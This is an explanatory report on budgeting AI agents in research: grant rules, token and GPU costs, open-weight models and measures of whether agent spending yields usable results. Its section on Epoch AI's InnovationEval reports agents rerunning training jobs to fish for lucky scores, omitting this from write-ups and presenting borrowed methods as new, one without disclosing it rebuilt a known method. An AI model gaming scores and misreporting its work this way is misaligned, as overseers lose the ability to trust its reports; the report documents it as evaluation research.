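Federal rules also generally let American universities move money between direct costs without asking the funder, as long as the project's aims stay the same, although funders can restrict large transfers. If the group at the example university moves $1,550 from tuition to tokens, it gets only $1,000 of tokens, because the university charges indirect costs on tokens but not on tuition.

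#### Buying from an AI company

Even an allowable purchase has to go through procurement, the university's process for approving suppliers and contracts. The university may want to check where the data goes, who owns the output and whether the provider can change its terms. If the provider is new to the university, these checks can take longer than the experiments. The group could save months by starting them when it submits its application instead of waiting for the award.

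Groups also have little idea what other universities pay. Oxford Law Blogs describes university licences for AI as confidential, and its author knew of no university that had published its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. Some prices are public, such as the $13 per user a month that the University of Pennsylvania lists for ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities. That price helps a group budget for chatbot seats, but not for a custom agent that uses the API.

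British education bodies have asked AI companies to be more open about costs and governance. Times Higher Education's *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs* (2026) reported their sector-wide statement on October 27, 2026. The statement said education and research should be able to adapt to new technology "without unnecessary disruption" or extra fees. Wonkhe's *Jisc explains procuring AI the sensible way* (2026) describes it as a "call to suppliers" that encourages education providers to buy AI the way they buy anything else. Jisc provides shared digital services to British universities and colleges.

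The statement follows a similar appeal to software companies in October 2024, whose signatories included Jisc and bodies representing university libraries, finance staff and IT departments. Jisc's *A sector call to software suppliers for collaboration*, an update 18 months later, reports that the sector's cost problems were getting worse. These appeals have no legal force, but a large group of buyers has more influence on a supplier than one laboratory. Clear prices and notice of changes would help research groups more than a small discount, because the groups could then write a budget that still made sense when the grant began.

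#### Bills with no fixed total

Finance offices like to approve a known amount, but an API bill depends on what the agents do. If a group overspends, the funder will not normally pay the difference, so the department has to. A hard spending limit on the account, such as $4,000 a year, solves most of this problem.

Prepaid credits give a known total cost, but a grant normally pays only for what the project uses before its end date. If a group buys $3,000 of credits in the last month and uses only $500, an auditor could reject the other $2,500. Several small purchases are safer than one large one, especially near the end of the grant.

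### Writing the budget line

A budget line is much easier for a reviewer to check if its unit is an agent run on a named model, at a dated price, than if it reads "AI tools, $4,000." The line also needs to separate the agent's own tokens from any model use inside its experiments. *Glite ARF* (2026), which describes a system of parallel coding agents for research, lists $498.31 of outside costs for one project, including $449.69 for API calls that the experiments made. That total excludes the agents that wrote and ran the code because they worked on subscriptions. The paper advises teams that pay by the token to budget for the agents separately.

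The quantity should come from the research plan and a few pilot runs. Costs can differ widely between tasks. In *Beyond the Library*, the tokens for one mathematical result would have cost $438 through the API, and those for another $2,481. If a group plans 200 runs a year and its pilots cost $16 each on average, like the ten imaginary ones in the section on the token bill, the basic estimate is $3,200 a year.

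Applicants can use the same ten pilots to set the contingency. The pilots' costs have a standard deviation of about $12.70. Dividing that by the square root of ten gives a standard error of about $4, which measures how far the pilots' average is likely to be from the true one. Since $4 is 25% of the $16 average, a 25% contingency is reasonable. It would still leave roughly a one in six chance of running short, and probably somewhat more, because a few runs cost far more than the rest.

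| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 200 × $16 | $3,200 |
| Contingency | 25% | $800 |
| Direct cost | | $4,000 |
| Indirect costs | 55% | $2,200 |
| Total charge to the grant | | $6,200 |

Thirty more pilot runs would cost about $480 but reduce the contingency by only $400. US federal rules accept a contingency if the applicant explains how they calculated it and the funder agrees, but they don't allow payments into a general reserve for unexpected events. If a research office dislikes the word "contingency", as some do, the group can spread the same $800 across the runs, budgeting $20 per run instead of $16, and explain why.

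A fallback model protects the project if the estimate is still too low. GPT-6.2 Sol's prices are a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's. If the group uses Astra and its runs turn out to cost $24 each, it could do 155 of its 200 runs on Astra and the other 45 on Sol for $3,990, assuming Sol needs the same number of steps. The group should include Sol in its pilots to check that it can do the task, keep the final comparisons on one model, and use the fallback for exploratory work. The fallback also helps if the provider withdraws the main model halfway through the grant.

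The justification then has to connect the money to the research, in language that a reviewer from another field can follow. For this example it might read:

> The project will carry out 200 agent runs a year. In each run, a language model writes and tests the code for one of the experiments in the research plan. Ten pilot runs cost $16 each on average at November 2026 prices, and the budget adds 25% because ten runs give only a rough average. The project will have its own account so the university can match every charge to this award, and spending on the account will be limited to $4,000 a year. If runs cost more than expected, exploratory work will move to a cheaper model that the group has already tested. The campus chatbot licence cannot be used for this work because it does not allow the group's software to send requests to the model.

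## Using university computing time and open-weight models

The typical grant in the previous section left $4,226 a year for tokens, but the same group may also have free use of a supercomputer. An allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours is worth $29,500 at the earlier rental price of $2.95 per GPU-hour, but the group can't use it to pay for runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, even one the size of the $14.86 example.

A research group can use its university computing time to run an open-weight model, or pay a company by the token for access to one, often cheaply. Either way, the model is some months behind the best closed ones.

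### Who can get public computing time

The table covers the main American and British routes. The British figures come from UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* and *AI open access call* (2026). The American figures come from UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) and Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers in the United States free computing.

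| Route | Size | Wait | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR start-up | capped, varies by machine | about two weeks | up to 3 months |
| NAIRR research project | depends on the request | 6 to 11 weeks | about 12 months |
| UK Gateway | up to 10,000 GPU-hours | about a month | 3 months |
| UK open access call (closed in July) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | at least 5 weeks after the deadline | 6 or 12 months |

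A NAIRR research request is at most three pages long. If a request arrives by the 15th of a month, NAIRR decides on it by the end of the following month, so missing the deadline by a day can add a month to the wait. According to the NAIRR Pilot, at least two reviewers read each proposal, and a committee with members from every computing provider then matches successful proposals to machines. A start-up allocation is a good way to measure how many GPU-hours a project needs before asking for more.

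Computing time generally cannot be spent on tokens, but NAIRR also offers some API credits. UCR Research Computing lists credits for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face among NAIRR's resources, and San Diego State University tells its researchers that an allocation may include API and cloud credits. An American group that needs a closed model should therefore request credits in the same application.

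Two other American routes give researchers access to larger shared machines. ACCESS, an NSF programme, gives researchers credits that they exchange for time on university supercomputers, at rates that differ by machine. In 2025 its smallest award was worth up to 400,000 credits and required little more than an abstract. The Department of Energy runs programmes for its own supercomputers. According to Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, one of these programmes now accepts proposals for up to three years, while another requires applicants for GPU time to show that their code is ready. In Europe, EuroHPC, which runs the shared European supercomputers, had monthly cut-off dates for development time requests in 2025.

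The UK's Gateway route is unusually open, accepting researchers from universities, companies and other organisations. Its scope includes AI-assisted research and hypothesis generation, so an agent project should qualify. The lead applicant needs a contract with their organisation that outlasts the project, which may rule out some doctoral students. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, sorts applications into three tiers after a light review and may use a partial lottery to choose within the top two. In the top tier, people who have never used the service get priority. A good application can therefore fail by chance, and the group would then have to apply again.

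A Gateway award would cover the Dublin project's 2,400 GPU-hours four times over. One run of OpenRSI's pre-training task takes 18,432 GPU-hours, which is more than the award provides even with the one-off 50% top-up available to groups that have used over 90% of their hours.

A safety nonprofit may have to contribute its own money. For feasibility studies and industrial research, the computing award can make up at most 70% of a small non-academic organisation's project costs, though universities are exempt from this limit. If UKRI valued 10,000 GPU-hours at $29,500, the nonprofit would need to show about $12,600 of other eligible spending.

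The larger UK call offered 8 million GPU-hours, enough for only five projects of the maximum size. Applicants each had to review up to five rival proposals, and those who didn't were disqualified. UKRI also reserves the right to pause a project's access when urgent national work needs the machine, so a project that has promised results by a conference deadline could miss it.

Research groups can often use campus clusters without submitting a proposal, but the clusters' rules can limit which models a group can run. The Dublin cluster allowed two GPUs per job. If each GPU has 80 GB of memory, as an H100 does, two can run a compressed model of about 120 billion parameters but have far too little memory for the largest open-weight models.

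### Buying an open-weight model by the token

For a group without spare processors, the simplest option is to pay a company that already runs the model. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Pro, the Chinese company's larger open-weight model, at $1.32 per million new input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens in peak hours. Without a cache discount, the example run would cost $31.86. That is slightly more than it cost on GPT-6 Astra in September with caching, so comparing the two figures would misleadingly show no saving.

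DeepSeek charges $0.044 per million re-read tokens, a thirtieth of its price for new ones, and lists no storage fee. This brings the cost of the example run down to $1.65. Every price halves outside peak hours, which are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, the working day in Beijing. A group in New York could run agents from breakfast to dinner at off-peak prices, but one in Paris would pay peak prices for part of the morning.

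Because anyone can run the published weights, other companies sell access to the same model. Doubleword, which mainly handles batch jobs, matches DeepSeek's peak prices for new input and output but charges three times as much for re-reading earlier input.

| Model and seller | Example run without caching | Example run with caching |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro from DeepSeek, off-peak | $15.93 | $0.82 |
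| V4 Pro from DeepSeek, peak | $31.86 | $1.65 |
| V4 Pro from Doubleword | $31.86 | $3.68 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $48.60 | $3.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $194.40 | $10.13 |

For any university that will not send its data to DeepSeek, the relevant price is in the Doubleword row. At that price, V4 Pro costs about as much as the closed model GPT-6.2 Sol, so saving money is no longer the main reason to choose it.

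The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is not especially cheap either. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists its price as $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as GPT-6.2 Sol's. Without caching, the example run would cost $48.60 on each model.

Low prices can also rise quickly. On August 16, DeepSeek raised V4 Pro's output price in peak hours from $0.87 to $3.96, an increase Fortune (2026) had reported three days earlier. Some published costs are now out of date. In the test by Li and colleagues, which ended in July, a research task cost an average of $4.30 on V4 Pro, compared with $16.50 on GPT-5.5. If DeepSeek's input price rose by the same proportion as its output price, the same task would now cost nearly $20 in peak hours.

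The agent software can affect cost as much as the model does. In *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran three existing research systems on V4 Pro, with tasks based on real papers. In their original form, the systems cost an average of $7.09, $15.44 and $69.31 per task at peak prices without caching. The most expensive, ARK, used 49 million input tokens and 1.2 million output tokens. On the five tasks that all three systems attempted, ARK scored slightly below EvoScientist, the $15.44 system, but with only one attempt per task, the difference could easily be due to chance.

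If ARK used caching to re-read text as efficiently as the example run does, its average task would cost about $7.55, of which $4.83 would be for output. For a system that writes a lot, on a model where re-reading text is cheap, the best way to save money is to make the system write less.

### When it pays to run the model yourself

A group that runs its own model pays by the hour. The formula for comparing that with an API is:

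cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine ÷ (tokens per second × 0.0036)

Multiplying tokens per second by 0.0036 gives millions of tokens per hour. Amazon's list price for a machine with eight H100s was $55.04 an hour in September 2026. At that price, a million tokens cost $3.06 if the machine handles 5,000 tokens a second and 76 cents if it handles 20,000. At the market rate of $2.95 an hour per chip, the same machine costs $23.60 an hour, and both per-million-token costs fall by more than half.

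The speed has to be measured with many agents running at once, because a graphics processor can work on many requests together and one agent leaves most of it idle.

Counting runs is easier than counting tokens because agents re-read so much. To match DeepSeek's peak price of $1.65 for the example run, the machine that costs $55.04 an hour has to complete 33 runs an hour. If each run takes four hours, about 134 agents must be running at all times. At $23.60 an hour, the number falls to 57.

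Suppose a test shows that the machine can complete 60 example runs an hour at full capacity. At Amazon's price, it costs less per run than DeepSeek at peak prices if the group uses more than 56% of the capacity it pays for. At the market rate, the threshold is 24%. At Amazon's price, the machine can't beat DeepSeek's off-peak price, because that would take 67 runs an hour.

Few laboratories have that much work. The worked budget in the section on experiments has 20 agent runs. If all 20 shared a rented machine for four hours, they would cost $220 at Amazon's price, compared with $33 through DeepSeek's API. The real rent would be higher because those agents spend much of their time waiting for training jobs, so the runs would take longer than four hours.

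#### Whether the model fits

A machine with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, and a model compressed to four bits per parameter needs half a gigabyte for every billion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. V4 therefore has more than 1.4 trillion parameters and needs more than 700 GB. That takes two machines, so the number of agents needed to break even doubles to about 267.

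Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It needs at least three machines, which cost $165 an hour at Amazon's price. Amazon's own open-weight model, Ergo, has about a trillion parameters and would fit on one machine, leaving roughly 100 GB for the text the agents are working on. That memory limits how many agents can share the machine, since each agent in the example run keeps an average of 119,500 tokens in its context.

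#### Using free hours well

A group with a free allocation pays no rent, but it can still waste its hours. One agent using an eight-GPU machine alone for four hours uses 32 GPU-hours, more than the 20 that each run in the worked budget uses for experiments. If ten agents share the machine for those four hours, each uses 3.2. A group should therefore save up its tasks and start them together.

A 10,000-hour Gateway award would keep eight processors running for 52 days. That is plenty for a project with dozens of agents, provided the model server doesn't sit idle while they wait for training jobs to finish. The group can shut the server down during long jobs and restart it afterwards, but a large model takes time to load and the server then has to reprocess every agent's context.

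Shared clusters also have some drawbacks for model servers. Many stop every job after a day or two, and some block internet access from the machines that run jobs, so an agent on those machines could not search for papers. It helps to ask the cluster's staff about both limits before applying for hours.

### Sharing one service among thousands of people

A university can pool enough users to keep a machine fully used, which a single laboratory can't do. CERIT-SC, a computing centre at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, runs open-weight models for academic users. e-INFRA CZ, the national research infrastructure it belongs to, reports that the service had 2,392 registered users and processed 315 billion tokens between January 1 and July 14, 2026. At comparable commercial prices, the same use would have cost about $222,000, or $14 per user per month.

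Over the 195 days, the service averaged about 18,700 tokens a second, which gives the formula a measured speed. The commercial price works out at 70 cents per million tokens. If one machine could carry the whole load, renting it at Amazon's list price would cost 82 cents per million, more than an API would, even with thousands of users. At the market rate, renting would cost about the same as an API if the load needed two machines, and more if it needed three.

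Owning the hardware changes the result. A DGX, Nvidia's ready-made server with eight processors, costs more than $500,000, which is more than $14 an hour over four years, before electricity, cooling and staff. Lukáš Hejtmánek, who leads the cloud computing unit at CERIT-SC, estimates that at current use the centre's hardware could pay for itself in about two years.

That estimate depends heavily on the 70-cent comparison. The example run on DeepSeek's API costs about 7 cents per million tokens, because nearly all of them are re-reads, which are cheap. If most of a service's traffic came from long agent runs, its hardware would save much less per token and could take far longer to pay off. CERIT-SC's average request was about 10,000 tokens, which suggests its traffic came mostly from shorter tasks.

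Cost is only one reason to run such a service. Prompts and answers at CERIT-SC can stay inside the academic network, and Hejtmánek notes that for some sensitive data this may be the only legal or ethical option. Students can also use the models for free. The centre keeps its own copies of the weights, so no company can withdraw a model halfway through a study.

Someone still has to watch for waste. CERIT-SC tracks token use, and a sudden surge usually comes from a programming error or a leaked access key. An agent also inspects the computing cluster every day, and one of its reports listed 12 graphics processors that people had reserved but were not using. At $2.95 an hour each, 12 idle H100s would waste about $850 a day, enough to pay for more than 500 example runs on V4 Pro.

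### How far behind the models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison excludes companies' unreleased models, so the full gap is probably larger.

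Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts open-weight models an average of four months behind closed ones since January on its index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis by Barry for the same group, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the cybersecurity scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

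Government testers found a different pattern with the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, rated it similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, which puts it further behind overall than in cybersecurity. The UK's AISI also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks. The size of the gap depends on the tests, so a single number for a whole field may be misleading.

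Public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. A research group's own tasks are a private benchmark, so the group should expect a lag closer to eight to ten months until its pilots show otherwise.

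The three-month lag and the $1.65 run also belong to different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months behind, but its list price is no lower than that of GPT-6.2 Sol. The $1.65 run used V4 Pro, which is cheap but weaker. Quoting the two figures together therefore overstates the savings.

#### The model as a tool and as a subject

Researchers who use a model only as a tool can often accept one that is a few months behind closed models. The agents in Anthropic's April study ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches the score of a closed model from September, so open-weight models can probably do much of the work that impressed people in the spring.

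The lag matters more when the model is the subject of the research. A group that wants to know whether the newest Claude model deceives its users has to test that model rather than an open-weight substitute. Research time adds to the delay. If a group starts a six-month study of Kimi K3.1 Pro now, its results will describe a level of ability that closed models reached nine months before publication. In cybersecurity, the delay would be about a year on Barry's estimate.

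Other questions can only be studied with open weights, because outsiders can't inspect a closed model's internal workings or retrain it freely. These usually include how models represent information and how training changes their behaviour. A sensible compromise is to develop the method on an open-weight model with free GPU-hours, then spend the token budget repeating the main behavioural tests on the newest closed models.

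### Deciding which model does what

A project can use different models for different tasks. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) divided the work of translating mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, planned the translation and broke it into parts. A specialist open-weight model with 119 billion parameters, running on local processors, wrote the Lean code and searched for proofs.

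Claude Code alone produced a correct translation within four attempts for 41.9% of the theorems. With the specialist model, it reached 79.8%, at $1.55 per attempt. The specialist alone reached 36.7%, at 32 cents per attempt. A cheap general model would probably help less, because Jana and colleagues had trained the specialist for this job, and its untrained predecessor reached only 15.7%.

On these figures, a group can save money by trying the cheap model first. Suppose it has 100 theorems and pays for four attempts at each. Giving them all to the pair costs $620. Giving them to the specialist first costs $128 and solves about 37, and giving the other 63 to the pair costs $392. The total is $520, and the group solves at least as many theorems.

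The saving depends on knowing which 37 are right. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the formal theorem means the same as the original. If a person has to check that, the checking soon costs more than the tokens.

A simple rule takes this into account. Let c be the cost of an attempt with the cheap model, C the cost with the expensive model, and k the cost of checking a result. Trying the cheap model first saves money if its chance of success is greater than:

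(c + k) ÷ (C + k)

V4 Pro costs $1.65 and Fable 5.2 costs $10.13. If an automatic check is free, V4 Pro saves money when it succeeds more than 16% of the time. If a researcher has to spend half an hour on each result, at $60 an hour, V4 Pro has to succeed more than 79% of the time. If each result needs a ten-hour audit, the threshold is almost 99%.

Cheap models suit work that a program can check, such as converting data between formats, fixing code that has good tests, or trying many settings and comparing them on a fixed score. Expensive models are better suited to choosing experiments, investigating surprising results and writing the final analysis, where mistakes are harder to notice. A group can estimate a cheap model's success rate by giving it ten or twenty typical tasks.

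If results can be checked automatically, the group can also run the cheap model several times and keep the best result. In the test by Li and colleagues, scores ran from 0 to 1, and the strongest model's average was 0.237 above the weakest model's. When only the best of each model's three attempts counted, the gap shrank to 0.122. The weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less reliably.

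Handing over whole tasks is better than switching models every few steps. A provider's stored text works only for the model that processed it, so a new model has to read the entire context at full price. Switching to Fable 5.2 with an average prompt from the example run costs about $1.20, and ten switches would cost more than the whole run. If the expensive model instead gives the cheap one a short brief and gets back a short report, neither has to read the other's history.

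For a small project, even a well-chosen split of work between models may not save enough to justify the effort. Moving all 20 runs in the worked budget from GPT-6.2 Astra to V4 Pro would cut the token bill from $341 to $33. The $308 saved equals about five hours of a researcher's time at $60 an hour, and setting up a second model and checking its weaker results could easily take longer.

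## Judging whether the spending buys research

Switching models would cut the worked budget by $308. Whether the remaining $4,867 is well spent depends on how many of the project's results are true, which the price of an agent-hour doesn't measure.

If each of the 20 runs takes four hours, the $341 of tokens comes to $4.26 per agent-hour. If a queue for processors stretches each run to 24 hours, the figure falls to 71 cents, although the agents have done the same work. An agent that reruns a useless method all day can also cost no more per hour than one that makes a discovery.

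A better measure is the cost per result that survives checking:

cost per surviving result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts that survive

One attempt in the worked budget costs about $76 in tokens and experiments. If a researcher audits every attempt for $600 and one in ten survives the audit, each surviving result costs $6,760. Halving the $76 would save only 6% of that, while doubling the survival rate would save half. A group that audits only its most promising results spends much less, but may miss a good result that the agent described badly.

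Automatic scores tend to overstate how much of an agent's work is usable. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the collection of bugs described earlier. A usable fix therefore costs about twice as much as a passing one.

Replacing the human judge with an AI judge is risky too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that inspects finished freelance work and decides whether a client would accept it. The developers tuned it on work from four older AI systems, which human judges had accepted 3.3% of the time. It then accepted far too much of the work from two newer models.

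### The budget at which people become better value

In July 2026 METR proposed comparing agents with people using a measure that includes the cost of experiments as well as labour. This measure, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress on a problem. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, so they had already made the easy improvements.

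To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants. They estimated that six of their improvements, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken about 140 hours, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every improvement from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six improvements where METR could compare, so METR scaled its estimates up and arrived at about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

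METR then gave six models one long run each, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had constant use of 32 H100s. Training times vary by chance, so METR retested every claimed improvement more than 40 times.

None of the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 held up in the retests, so both models had horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, respectively.

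The contest's maintainer said he would reject even real gains if they came from changes fitted too closely to the contest, such as stopping the training the moment the score reached the target. He would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves gains of 0.9% and 0.5%. If both runs used their full $10,000, an accepted 1% gain cost about $11,000 from Opus 4.8 and $20,000 from GPT-5.5, compared with $2,500 from a person.

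The agents would have looked much better if METR had stopped them sooner. METR also calculated horizons assuming that a human needs $1,000 or $10,000 for each 1%. The agent and the human have made the same progress at the horizon, so dividing the horizon by the assumed human cost per 1% gives the agent's progress at that point.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: progress | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: progress |
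|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

These are rough figures, and the $14,400 presumably extends the curve past the end of the run. But nearly all the progress came in the first $2,300 to $3,300, and GPT-5.5 spent about another $7,000 with almost no further progress.

The table also shows that the horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human progress, which METR calls highly uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon is $120 of work under one assumption and $14,400 under another. It ranks above GPT-5.5 under two of the three assumptions.

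Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to its own set-up, which gave agents constant access to 32 processors, so they ran many experiments they probably didn't need. It expects better software to lower the cost but not to lead to many more improvements. The human price excludes processors, which makes the agents look slightly too expensive by comparison. However, the two contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on processors for all their records, about 25 between them, and one said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute." A single $10,000 agent run would have used $7,000 to $9,000 on experiments alone.

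METR lists several other limits. The method covers only agents that work alone, on problems with a clear score and fairly steady progress. METR also doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on this contest, which could distort the horizons. The models tested are also no longer the best available. In a similar contest to train a small image classifier, the best of five runs with a Claude Fable model beat the record by 7.6%, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it.

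### Why a second run does not double the gain

Even if $1,000 of agent work beats $1,000 of human work, that does not mean a group should run the agent twice. METR explains why with a model based on apple picking. Agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, like a picker who can reach only the low branches. A second run adds less because the first has already found many of those improvements, just as a second picker of the same height finds fewer apples within reach.

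Suppose ten improvements are within an agent's reach, each worth 0.2%, and each run has a 60% chance of finding each one. The first run finds six on average, for a gain of 1.2%. The second also finds about six, but most are repeats, so it adds only 0.48%. The third adds 0.19%, and the total gain can't exceed 2% however many runs follow.

In this model, earlier work by agents reduces an agent's advantage over people, but earlier work by people doesn't. At least one of the improvements in METR's starting record was already AI-generated. A group that runs an agent on a popular benchmark may find that other people's agents have already made the easy improvements, while a problem from its own laboratory still has easy improvements left to make.

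A group should also stop paying for an agent before it reaches its horizon. METR's rule is to hand over to people once the next bit of progress costs more from the agent than from them. Suppose an agent gains 1% for its first $500 and has gained a total of 1.3% by the time it has spent $3,250. A person would also charge $3,250 for 1.3%, so that is the agent's horizon. But the agent's last 0.3% cost $2,750, and a person would have charged $750 for it. The group should have stopped at $500, when it had saved $2,000 compared with paying a person.

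### Research questions without a score

Most research can't be scored by timing it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open questions with a method they call shadow evaluation. The Princeton-led team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write its own paper, with $3,000 in API credits, further credits for processors, and access to the open internet. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

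Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report from *Nature*, describes agents that studied how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck, and noticed when they had made something up.

The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and complained of arbitrary experiments and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

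More money would probably not have helped. Both agents left over half of their API budget unspent, although they could see the remaining balance and had been told to use it. Each paper therefore cost less than $1,500 in API credits, plus the cost of processors. A group could generate dozens of papers at that price, but people would have to review them. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two because each review took experts days. At $60 an hour, two days of an expert's time costs $960.

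The two agents started with ideas much like the original authors'. They tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

The agents also had plenty of warning. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that a group on a small budget could use AI reviews as a cheap way to spot trouble, checking the run after a bad review but not taking a good one as proof of much. *Nature*'s report also quotes a critic who thought that software with tighter controls would fix some of the failures. Kirgis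 and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, with the same time and API budget, and saw nearly all the same failures. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a separate test of agents that take a project from idea to paper, likewise concludes that compute is not the bottleneck and that an AI reviewer's verdict can't be trusted on its own.

Three failures are still a small sample, since an agent that succeeded 63% of the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of twenty. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. But none of the reviewed papers came close to acceptance.

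Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so any money spent on those designs bought no usable results.

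### Reinventing a known method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval falls between the two kinds of test, because the agent has to invent something but a score shows how well it works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The agents had to devise a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access to find it.

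Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $8,850 at the H100 price used earlier. Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only what the rules allowed, the figure fell to 15%, and that remaining gain seemed to come from existing techniques. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

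Both agents had rerun nearly identical training jobs until chance produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Both agents also presented their methods as new, though their notes showed they had built on existing work. Someone who read only the reports would have counted two successes, and would have needed time to go through the logs to find out otherwise.

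Two models released while Epoch AI was finishing the study were probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. Claude Fable 5 could not match the original even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

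The comparison sets a high bar for the agents, though, because SDPO is a human success that Epoch AI chose after the fact. A human team with $8,850 of processor time would often have produced nothing publishable either. A fairer test of value for money would also count the people whose ideas failed. Agents did far better in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, where they could submit repeated attempts and have each one reliably scored.

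### Are agents getting cheaper or dearer than people?

A group writing a three-year grant application also has to guess future costs. Much of the evidence comes from METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every four months in recent years. But if the cost of reaching each new horizon rises faster than the horizon itself, agents are becoming worse value compared with people, even as they complete longer tasks.

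Two calculations from METR's data give opposite answers about whether agents' costs are rising. The pessimistic one takes the budget per task beyond which more spending stops improving a model's time horizon, and divides it by that horizon to get an hourly cost, which appears to be rising exponentially. The optimistic one takes tasks near the horizon that the model completed, and divides the token cost by what a person would have cost. For frontier models this ratio is typically about 3% and shows no upward trend.

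The calculations differ because one uses the amount a model is allowed to spend on each task and the other uses the amount it actually spends. When GPT-5 completed a task of one to two hours, it typically spent $1.29. But it needed an allowance of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of that length, because the horizon also depends on successes at much longer and more expensive tasks. Dividing that allowance by the horizon makes an hour of work look 9 to 64 times as expensive as the typical successful task suggests. The pessimistic trend also depends heavily on GPT-5 and an earlier OpenAI model, o3, whose costs are estimated from the prices of o1, a particularly expensive model.

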